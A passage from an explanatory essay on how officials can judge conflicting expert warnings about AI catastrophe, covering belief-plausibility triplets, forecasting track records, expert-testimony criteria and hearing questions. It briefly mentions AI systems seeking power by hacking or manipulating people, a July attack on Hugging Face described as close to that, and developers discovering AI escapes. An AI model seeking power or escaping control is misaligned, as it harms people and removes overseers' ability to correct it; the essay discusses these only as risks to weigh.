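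All three answers are sensible, but only one is a probability. They would all be the same number if you had seen every face of the die. Lohn argues that for AI, not knowing the hidden faces matters far more than the randomness of the roll, because there is no history of repeated AI catastrophes to learn from and much about the technology is poorly understood.

An expert's position can be written as a triplet, [C, N, I], whose parts add up to one. C is the expert's certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is the certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. Then

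Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N

Probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The formula for probability simply leaves ignorance out and compares the evidence on each side.

### Two experts who both say 25%

The worried participants in the eight-week study began with a median estimate of 25%. Lohn shows that two experts could both answer 25% and mean very different things.

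| Triplet | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

An expert with the upper triplet claims to know everything relevant. For this expert, the chance of catastrophe is like the chance of drawing a heart from a full pack of cards, and further research would not change it. An expert with the lower triplet knows almost nothing, and the little evidence available happens to favor no catastrophe by three to one. One new discovery might change that estimate completely, which is a good reason to fund research before doing anything irreversible.

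The triplets also suggest that the skeptics and the worried participants may disagree about less than it seems. A skeptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would give a probability of 0.1%, and a worried expert with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would give 25%. Both would see the same strength of evidence for a catastrophe. Their probabilities would differ only because the skeptic has substantial reasons to think people will be safe and the worried expert has hardly any.

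This is possible, but nobody asked the participants the questions that would test it. Their stated reasons suggest that they disagreed about the evidence on both sides, since the worried group found the fate of less intelligent species persuasive and the skeptics did not. Asking those questions would still be useful, because an official would then know whether to press the experts on the case for danger or the case for safety.

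### Adding two opinions together

Officials usually hear from several experts and have to combine their estimates. Suppose expert A is 15% certain of a catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. The combined estimate depends mainly on what A means by the remaining 85% and what B means by the remaining 80%.

If the rest is ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the remaining 0.32 is the combined Belief in a catastrophe. Plausibility is 1 because neither expert has any evidence of safety. The combined Belief is higher than either expert's own, much as two witnesses who saw different parts of a crime make a stronger case than one.

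If each expert places the rest of their confidence in safety, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Their agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and their agreement on safety is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence contradicts the other's. There are two popular ways to deal with this conflict.

*Yager's rule* treats conflict as ignorance, on the view that if experts contradict each other, we know less than they think. This gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and divides what is left by 0.71. This gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042.

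| What the experts mean by the rest | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| "It won't happen" | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| "It won't happen" | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |

The same "15%" and "20%" can therefore produce a Belief of 32% or 3%. The choice of rule matters less when both experts admit to a lot of ignorance. If an analyst in the second case treats each expert as only 30% reliable and counts the other 70% as ignorance, both rules give a Belief of about 8% and a Plausibility of nearly 60%.

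Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. AI experts mostly read the same papers and follow the same incidents, so combining their views with either rule would count the same evidence twice. For experts who have drawn different conclusions from shared evidence, Lohn recommends *logarithmic pooling*, which works roughly like an average. For the two 30%-reliable experts, it gives a Belief of 0.052, between their individual figures of 0.045 and 0.06.

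### What the method can't do

Lohn concedes that having several rules that can produce strange and conflicting results is an important shortcoming. In a famous example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also allows 1% for a tumour. Dempster's rule discards everything they disagree about and assigns a probability of 100% to the tumour, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

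The formula for probability can also mislead. An expert whose triplet is [0.001, 0, 0.999] has very little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, yet the formula gives a probability of 100%. The probability means very little when an expert is almost entirely ignorant, and an official would do better to look at the triplet.

The method also doesn't create any evidence. Experts have to guess at C and N just as they guess at a probability, and Lohn warns officials to be equally skeptical of both. The new guesses might be worse, since analysts have had more practice with probabilities, or better, if people find it easier to judge how much they know than what will happen. There is no record of AI catastrophes to test this against, and Lohn accepts that probability may turn out to be the best tool. The method's main purpose is to help people communicate what they think, and accuracy is secondary.

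Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and that these could motivate stronger action. But a Plausibility of 99.7% means only that there is almost no evidence against the claim, which is also true of many wild claims that nobody has investigated. Reporting it as a 99.7% chance of doom would be a worse mistake than those people already make with p(doom).

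Officials can get most of the benefit without the mathematics. Lohn advises them to keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The CBS News headline about Hubinger's estimate, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, included neither answer. Someone might say 10% because there is good evidence on both sides, which would mean experts understand the risk fairly well, or because there is hardly any evidence on either side, which would mostly mean that nobody knows.

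## Does a good forecasting record show who is right about catastrophe?

One way to choose between experts who disagree is to check whose earlier predictions came true. For AI, the results show fairly clearly that most forecasters underestimated the speed of progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it by more than AI experts did. The results are of little help on catastrophe, because the more accurate forecasters' views of the danger don't differ noticeably from those of the less accurate ones.

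### How to score a forecast

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the Cold War disagreed about how it was going and what would happen next. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this raised the question of what "expert" meant. Tetlock later helped run tournaments in which people gave probabilities for questions with a deadline and a clear answer, so that organisers could score the forecasts.

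A common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two people forecast rain for tomorrow, and it rains:

- The one who said 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- The one who said 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.

A lower score is better, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.25. One wet day is weak evidence about either person, so scorers average over many questions.

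Forecasters are *well calibrated* if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is valuable, but it isn't enough to make a forecast useful. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

Crowd forecasts can be well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million forecasting questions and contracts, in which events happened roughly as often as the crowd expected, but with systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

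Individuals forecasting AI have been much too confident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer (*Forecasting AI 2025 update*, 2025). One question was what percentage of entrants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat. Readers could have answered "between 0% and 100%", but they chose such narrow ranges that at most half could contain the right answer, whatever it turned out to be.

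### What the 2022 forecasters got wrong

By mid-2025, the answers were known for 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament on existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared those answers with the forecasts and found that AI had done much better than either group expected.

| Result that AI reached | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
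| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but still did not do well. If each group's figure for the Olympiad were a single forecast, the superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.95 and the experts' would be 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score.

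Caution helped the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were further off. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

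An official who trusts superforecasters on AI because of their general record is therefore relying on their success in other subjects. The case for preferring the experts is also weaker than it looks in the table. The four rows are not independent tests, since anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all of them wrong.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. This makes such scores hard to use for judging warnings, because a rule that always predicts "no catastrophe" will have a perfect record until a catastrophe happens.

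Participants' accuracy had no significant correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that participants agreed much more about AI's near future than about its dangers. This is one likely reason for the lack of a significant correlation, since people who make similar near-term forecasts get similar accuracy scores even if they disagree about the risks.

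### Later forecasts

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Most respondents followed the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction.

They predicted test scores well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI system reached 40.7%. They overestimated the score on one programming test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated the score on a hacking test (62% forecast, 82% actual).

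They did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the real share. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. That rating is the company's judgement of what its models could do, so it isn't evidence that anyone has used them to make a weapon.

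Here too, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. He finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted would happen in six months took between six and eighteen.

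Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts, but it had reached 94% by September.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an outstanding problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had been closer, but their median forecast was only a 60%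 chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

Todd isn't a neutral judge. He argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he marks his own forecasts down too, and the main figures are easy to check. He also reports that most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. That is a point in favour of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect adoption to lag far behind invention.

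In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and the superforecasters had raised their forecasts more. The superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks, with an 80% success rate, by 2028, while the experts' median forecast is 2030.

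Even the revised forecasts soon looked likely to be too low. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that AI could complete at that success rate took a human expert 1.5 hours. Both groups expected this to rise to about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Why being right about speed is not enough

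Predicting what AI will be able to do is different from predicting what harm will follow. *AI 2027*, the scenario that sceptics criticise for its chain of unobserved steps, illustrates the difference. Events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described, according to Todd, who links to an estimate by the scenario's writers. *AI 2027* deserves credit for that, since most people thought it far too aggressive. But someone could predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about whether a superintelligence would turn on people, because that depends on its goals and how people respond.

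The speed of AI progress is still somewhat relevant to the danger. The sceptics in the eight-week study argued partly that the world changes slowly, and that argument is weaker now. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the risk of catastrophe about five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. Officials who accept that judgement should worry more when progress is faster than expected.

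Skill at short-run questions may also not carry over to long-run ones, and nobody has run enough eighty-year forecasts to find out who is good at them. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that tournament questions are narrow, tied to a date and easy to verify, whereas real problems are messy. Superforecasters are the most accurate 1.5% or so of the volunteers who answered tournament questions.

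Using AI forecasters doesn't avoid the difficulty. They now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), but researchers don't yet know how much that success declines on other kinds of questions.

Another problem is that nobody would survive to confirm a correct prediction of extinction, so people can only ever see such predictions fail.

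Quiet years are weak evidence too. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the annual risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% or 0.01%, and a year passes without one. If the risk is 1%, the chance of a quiet year was 99%. If it is 0.01%, the chance was 99.99%. The official should now put the probability that the higher figure is correct at

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.9999) = 49.75%

If a policymaker starts out thinking that the annual risk of an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, ten years without one would lower the probability of the 1% figure only from 50% to 47.5%. It would take about 230 such years to make the 0.01% figure ten times as likely as the 1% figure. Yet a government might reasonably spend very different sums on the two risks, because one is a hundred times the other.

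A long period without a catastrophe can count against a very high estimate of its annual probability, as it does for nuclear war. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is harder to refute, because unless he has a figure far above 10% in mind, he expects the decade to pass without a catastrophe.

### Predictions that failed

Many of the people who now warn about AI have made predictions that failed. In 2016, before he became known for such warnings, Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) counts that as a miss. The former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away was also wrong.

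The blog post *2025 in AI predictions* lists more predictions. Elon Musk, who has warned about AI for years and also sells AI products, said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The post judges both predictions false or mostly false. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said in 2025 that AI capable of causing hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage seemed likely to arrive by the end of the year. The post rates this "likely false". It is hard to be sure because Brundage predicted a capability rather than an actual disaster.

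Sceptics have made wrong forecasts too. In January 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, but chatbots could answer such questions little more than a year later. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast the kind of progress in mathematics that AI made the following year. Todd reports that Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". But Marcus correctly predicted that no AI system would complete more than four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of 2025.

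Lists like these can give almost any impression, depending on how someone compiles them. Most of the predictions about 2025 in the blog post overestimated AI, while Todd found that most forecasters underestimated it. Both can be right because they drew on different sources. The blog post collects striking public statements, and people who make such statements about the next year tend to expect a lot to happen. Todd relied more on surveys and panels, which include people who would never post a prediction online.

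A tally of hits and misses also doesn't show how large the misses were. One forecaster in the blog post gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. OpenAI published its computer-checked solution a little over eight months after that year ended. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey was wrong by about 28 years.

### Forecasts that would separate the camps

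A question is a useful test if the two sides expect different answers and the answer would change somebody's mind. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for such questions in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, and turned their answers into 75 questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100.

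The researchers scored each question by the value of its answer, as a percentage of the value of knowing for certain whether extinction would happen. The best question, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and draw an ineffective response, scored 6.3%. Another, on whether by 2030 AI systems would do something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year, scored 3.6%. The best of the popular questions from forecasting websites scored less than 0.3%. Eight people are too few for the exact figures to mean much, but the gap suggests that the popular questions would do less to settle the argument.

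Incidents are probably the most promising test. One of the 75 questions is whether developers will have to disable or destroy an expensive AI system by 2050 because it has sought power, for example by hacking or by manipulating people. The July attack on Hugging Face came close to this description 24 years before the deadline, though whether it would count depends on exactly what OpenAI had to shut down.

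The two sides would learn from different events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics would respond most to lethal new technologies and to demonstrations of AI seeking power. The worried participants cared more about whether alignment research was succeeding. Progress in many AI capabilities, which is most of what Epoch AI and Todd scored, was not a major source of disagreement between them. Both groups would also take notice if their own peers changed their minds, which is a reason to pay attention when someone like Christiano does.

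Some tests will produce results every year. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025. The institute's median expert expects $35 billion in 2028 if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. Losses near the higher figure would be evidence that faster AI progress brings more harm, but would not show that the harm could become catastrophic.

The speed of automated research would test the idea of an intelligence explosion. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the *AI 2027* team, tracks a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. People who expect an explosion should predict that progress will accelerate sharply soon after such milestones, while those who expect experiments, computing power or slow adoption to hold it back should predict that it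 won't. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters on this subject.

The camps also disagree about how well society will respond, and spending is one measure of that. A sceptic who trusts companies and governments to react in time should expect spending on safeguards to keep pace with spending on more capable models, and developers to discover escapes within days instead of months. A warner should expect safeguard spending to fall behind and escapes to take longer to discover. The institute's panel has already forecast one kind of response, giving a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will block or restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

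Officials can ask advisers from both camps for written, dated forecasts like these. If the advisers give the same numbers, the results can't help officials choose between them. The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

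## How can a non-specialist tell a credible warning from an alarmist one?

A warning is alarmist if the person giving it claims more confidence in a disaster than the evidence supports. Promising safety with more confidence than the evidence supports is the opposite mistake, and officials should test both kinds of claim in the same way. A warning doesn't become alarmist just because the disaster fails to happen. If a forecaster has good reasons to put the chance of a flood at 10%, they should expect no flood nine times out of ten.

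People without technical training can rarely check an argument about AI themselves, but they can find out exactly what someone is claiming, what that person saw first hand, whether supporters reached the same view independently, and how the person responds to objections. These checks are good for exposing unsupported claims but much less useful for settling a dispute between two well-informed experts about what a future system would do.

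### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He suggested looking at five things: each expert's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what people qualified to judge say about their competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

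The arguments are the hardest to use, because only specialists can verify many of the statements in them. A legislator who can't check a claim about what happens inside a neural network can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first expert knows more, even if the listener can't judge the answers. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can also produce them. A company's policy staff will usually have had more practice at hearings than a researcher who resigned last month, so they may sound more polished whether or not the company is right.

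Credentials are a form of agreement, because they show that established experts accept someone as competent in the field's methods and basic facts. They won't reveal a mistake that the whole field shares.

### When agreement counts

Suppose an official thinks a claim has about a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99. An expert then endorses it, and the official thinks this expert is twice as likely to endorse such a claim when it is true as when it is false. The endorsement should double the odds to 2 to 99.

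An official may hear five experts like this express the same view. If they reached it independently, each one doubles the odds, so the odds rise 32 times (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2), from 1:99 to 32:99, and the claim's probability goes from 1% to about 24%. If one expert reached the view and the other four repeated it, the odds only double, and the probability rises to about 2%.

Goldman proves the general point. Once you know that expert X believes something, the agreement of a second expert, Y, multiplies the odds by

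P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is false)

If Y is a devoted follower who agrees with X whatever the truth is, both probabilities are 1 and Y's agreement doesn't change the odds that X is right. The same is true if Y agrees with X 80% of the time regardless of the truth. But if Y agrees 90% of the time when X is right and 60% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5. Y's agreement is evidence for X's claim as long as Y is more likely to agree when X is right, even if Y isn't completely independent.

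A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Three independent experts who each double the odds that a claim is true raise them eightfold. If twenty people on the other side all repeat one argument of the same strength, together they only halve the odds, which are still four times what they were at the start.

This matters for AI because open letters are common in the field. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies called for tools to slow the automation of AI development, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). That is good evidence that worry is common among those employees, but not that they each reached it independently, since many of the signatories will have read the same reports and talked to the same colleagues. The risk-communication specialist Peter Sandman (2017) similarly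 complains that even expert opinion is mostly second-hand, because experts who haven't read the key studies repeat what others say the studies found. Agreement among sceptics who quote one another should also count for less than independent agreement.

It helps to know how each expert reached their conclusion. An expert adds a lot by running a separate experiment, or by looking hard for flaws in someone else's argument and finding none. The outside investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face were partly independent. They worked from OpenAI's own logs, so a gap in the logs could have misled them as well as the company, but they could catch the company misreading what the logs did record.

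Officials can also take the independence test too far. Biologists agree about evolution partly because they trained on the same textbooks, and they are still right. Agreement among experts who share sources is weaker evidence than independent agreement, but it is usually still evidence.

### Experts with something to gain

Money affects what experts report. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have paid for studies of the more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone cheated. But it suggests that a favourable result from a company-sponsored study is only weak evidence, because such studies rarely reach unfavourable conclusions. An unfavourable result deserves attention because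 it is unusual.

An official who applies this test strictly to AI will discount nearly everyone who has worked with the most capable unreleased models, because they work for the companies that made them or used to. Former employees may still own shares or have new jobs that depend on the issue. That leaves mainly people who haven't seen the systems in question. Axios calls it reckless not to take the insiders seriously, given what they can see. Their access is a good reason to believe them about what a model has done, but a much weaker reason to believe their forecasts of how armies, hospitals and voters will respond to AI, a subject they know no better than many outsiders do.

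It is also unclear whether the insiders' interests push them to exaggerate the risk or play it down. A warning might raise a company's value by making its product sound powerful, or lower it by bringing on regulation. Officials can't correct for a bias unless they know its direction.

Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because colleagues who share it can't expose it. AI companies probably attract people who already expect superintelligence, so their staff might agree with one another even if the evidence were thin. University researchers who have spent their careers on rival approaches to AI could have the opposite bias.

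Sandman assumes that every expert is biased, whether by money, ideology, peer pressure or the wish to seem consistent. He advises anyone trying to convince sceptics to find an expert who leans the other way. An official can apply the same idea when listening to experts. If a long-standing optimist admits a danger, or a long-standing critic of the industry offers reassurance, habit is a less likely explanation. But any large field will contain a few converts in each direction, and journalists are good at finding them.

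That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something others don't. This test works poorly for AI catastrophe, because nobody can build up a record of predicting extinctions, and accuracy about the speed of AI progress has so far been almost no help in judging who is right about the danger.

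### Anderson's checklist for citizens

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012), Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman. She thinks people with a high-school education and an internet connection can usually judge whom to believe, and she tries to show this for human-caused global warming. Her criteria cover expertise, honesty, responsibility and consensus.

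She ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, up to the researchers who lead the field in question. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, faked data and repeatedly misrepresenting opponents. Responsible experts share their data, submit their work to other scientists before taking it to the press, and answer objections. If the great majority of trustworthy experts agree, laypeople should accept what they say, even if a few dissent. Until such agreement exists, she advises laypeople to suspend judgement.

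Critics reply that spotting fabricated data or surveying a scientific literature takes research training that laypeople lack. Officials are better placed than the citizens Anderson had in mind, since they can hire staff, demand documents and sometimes compel people to testify. But most of her criteria still give disappointing results for AI.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, are all on the top rung of the ladder, yet Hinton and Bengio fear a catastrophe that LeCun considers absurd. It is also unclear which field's ladder to use, since a leading authority on training language models might know very little about epidemics. The publication test works poorly too, because AI companies and government testers mostly announce results on their own websites, and a model might be obsolete by the time a journal had reviewed a paper on it. There is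 no consensus to accept, and an official who suspends judgement about who is right still has to decide what to do.

Her test of whether someone responds to objections works better. In her example, a person who denies evolution says there are no fossils of creatures in transition between species. A palaeontologist lists a series that runs from four-legged land animals to modern whales, and the denier just repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier hasn't answered. In arguments about AI, a sceptic who still says that AI only does what people tell it to, without addressing the July attack, fails this test. So does someone warning of catastrophe who is asked how a computer program would kill people in remote villages and replies only that it would be very intelligent.

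### The Cassandra coefficient

In their 2017 book *Warnings*, Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, two former White House security officials, asked how governments could recognise a correct warning before the disaster. The question was personal for Clarke, who had warned about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001. The book calls people whose correct warnings are ignored "Cassandras", after the prophet in Greek myth whom Apollo cursed so that nobody would believe her.

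They began with disasters that an expert had predicted and the authorities had failed to prevent. The accountant Harry Markopolos told American regulators for years that Bernard Madoff's investment fund had to be a fraud. The seismologist Yukinobu Okamura told a Japanese safety panel in 2009 that an enormous ancient tsunami had struck the coast near the Fukushima nuclear plant, two years before another one wrecked it. Other cases included Hurricane Katrina and the financial crisis of 2008. Clarke and Eddy looked for what these episodes had in common and turned it into a set of questions they call the Cassandra coefficient, which is more of a checklist than a formula. It has four parts:

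- **The warner.** Is this a proven technical expert who argues from data, questions accepted opinion and feels personally responsible for preventing the disaster? Such people may also be anxious or abrasive, which makes them easy to dismiss.
- **The issue.** Has nothing like it happened before? Does it sound outlandish, or too big to think about?
- **The decision-makers.** Is it unclear whose job it is to respond? Are the people in charge busy with other things, unable to follow the argument, or ideologically opposed to the remedy?
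- **The critics.** Do they have careers or money invested in the accepted view? Are they real experts, and are they rejecting the warning or merely waiting for complete proof?

The second half of the book applies these questions to people warning about dangers that had not yet happened, including pandemics, rising seas and AI. It names Yudkowsky as the possible Cassandra for AI. Clarke and Eddy thought such warnings deserved serious investigation, which doesn't mean they expected them to come true. Yudkowsky is self-taught and has no degree, so he would do badly on Anderson's ladder, which shows that two respectable tests can give different results for the same person.

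The main objection is to how they chose their cases. They studied warnings that had come true, so they could learn how often correct warners have a certain trait, but not how often mistaken ones do. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 warnings are correct, and the checklist flags 8 of those. If it also flags a tenth of the 990 false alarms, it will flag 107 warnings in total, and about 7% of them will be correct. If it flags half of the false alarms, fewer than 2% of the flagged warnings will be correct. The successes are the same in both cases, so an official can't learn from them which percentage is closer to the truth.

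False alarms from people with the right traits are easy to find. Paul Ehrlich was a trained biologist who argued from population data, felt a duty to speak out and met plenty of resistance. His 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, which didn't happen. Clarke and Eddy count the bank analyst Meredith Whitney among their successful Cassandras for her warnings before the 2008 crisis. But in December 2010, with much the same traits, she predicted 50 to 100 sizeable defaults by American cities and counties, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and they never came.

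Half of the checklist also doesn't help in judging whether a warning is correct. Busy officials and self-interested critics make a government more likely to ignore a correct warning, but people with baseless warnings can point to them too. The people warning about AI in 2026 were hardly being ignored, since Coxon's announcement had more than 150 million views within two days.

The book's useful lesson may be that some warnings can be checked without assessing the character of the person giving them. In the Madoff case, Markopolos pointed out that Madoff's supposed strategy would have needed more stock options than existed on the exchange. A regulator could check that by counting the options.

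### Two tests for judges

Eric Johnson, the law professor who wrote about the collider lawsuits, considered a similar problem. A judge can't redo a physicist's calculation, but refusing to look at it would let the physicists decide their own case. He proposed two ways for courts to examine the reasoning without redoing the calculation.

A non-specialist can first look at who assessed the risk and how they argued. It matters what the assessors stand to lose if the project stops, whether their organisation welcomes bad news, how many steps the argument has, and how new the theory is. Someone who wants a particular answer and relies on a long, novel argument can easily make mistakes without noticing.

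A second way is to compare how these experts reason about risk in their own field with how they reason about it elsewhere. People tend to hold others to stricter standards than themselves. A non-specialist might ask an AI executive whether a company could get a permit to build a chemical plant next to a city by saying that it took safety very seriously. They might ask a sceptic who wants an actual catastrophe as proof that AI is dangerous whether governments should also have waited for an asteroid to hit a city before tracking asteroids.

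Neither of these can show that a claim is false. CERN's reviewers had a stake in the collider, but their final argument was a good one. Industries also differ in ways that may justify different standards. For instance, AI might bring far greater benefits than another chemical plant. The comparison is meant to make the expert explain the difference.

### Seven questions for a hearing

An official can put the same questions to people who warn and people who reassure. The order matters a little, because discussing evidence is pointless until the claim is clear, and asking about motives too early tends to turn a hearing into an argument about character. The answers below are invented.

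| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What exactly do you expect, by when, and how likely is it? | "A 5% chance that an AI-assisted attack kills a million people by 2035." | "This changes everything." Or: "Our model is safe." |
| 2. How would it happen, and which steps has anyone observed? | "The first two steps happened in July. The third is my guess." | "It would find a way." Or: "People will stay in control." |
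| 3. What did you see yourself, and which records should we ask for? | "I read the incident log for 12 May. Ask for that." | "Everyone in the company knows." |
| 4. Who reached the same view from different evidence? | "A government laboratory ran its own tests." | "Hundreds of experts signed our letter." |
| 5. What do you gain or lose if we believe you? | "I own shares in a competitor." | "I only care about the truth." |
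| 6. What is the best argument against you, and what would change your mind? | "If the next two models pass tests they can't recognise, I'll halve my estimate." | "There are no serious arguments against it." |
| 7. Would you accept this reasoning from another industry? | "No, and this is why AI should be treated differently." | "You can't compare AI with anything." |

The second question is also the place to ask how strong the evidence is on each side, as Lohn recommends.

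Witnesses who know these questions in advance can rehearse convincing answers to all of them. A precise number may be only a guess, so "I don't know, and this is what I would need to find out" can be a better answer to the first question. The third question is unfair to witnesses who have signed confidentiality agreements, unless the hearing can protect them. A witness can also answer all seven questions badly and still be right, but someone else will then have to make the argument properly. Bad answers show only that this witness has given officials little reason to believe the claim.

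### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Coxon spent about three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, before he resigned in September 2026. Politicians reacted quickly, and by the end of that week one House Democrat was saying, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency", according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. But some of the claims Coxon made in September, and later to the New York City Council, are much better supported than others.

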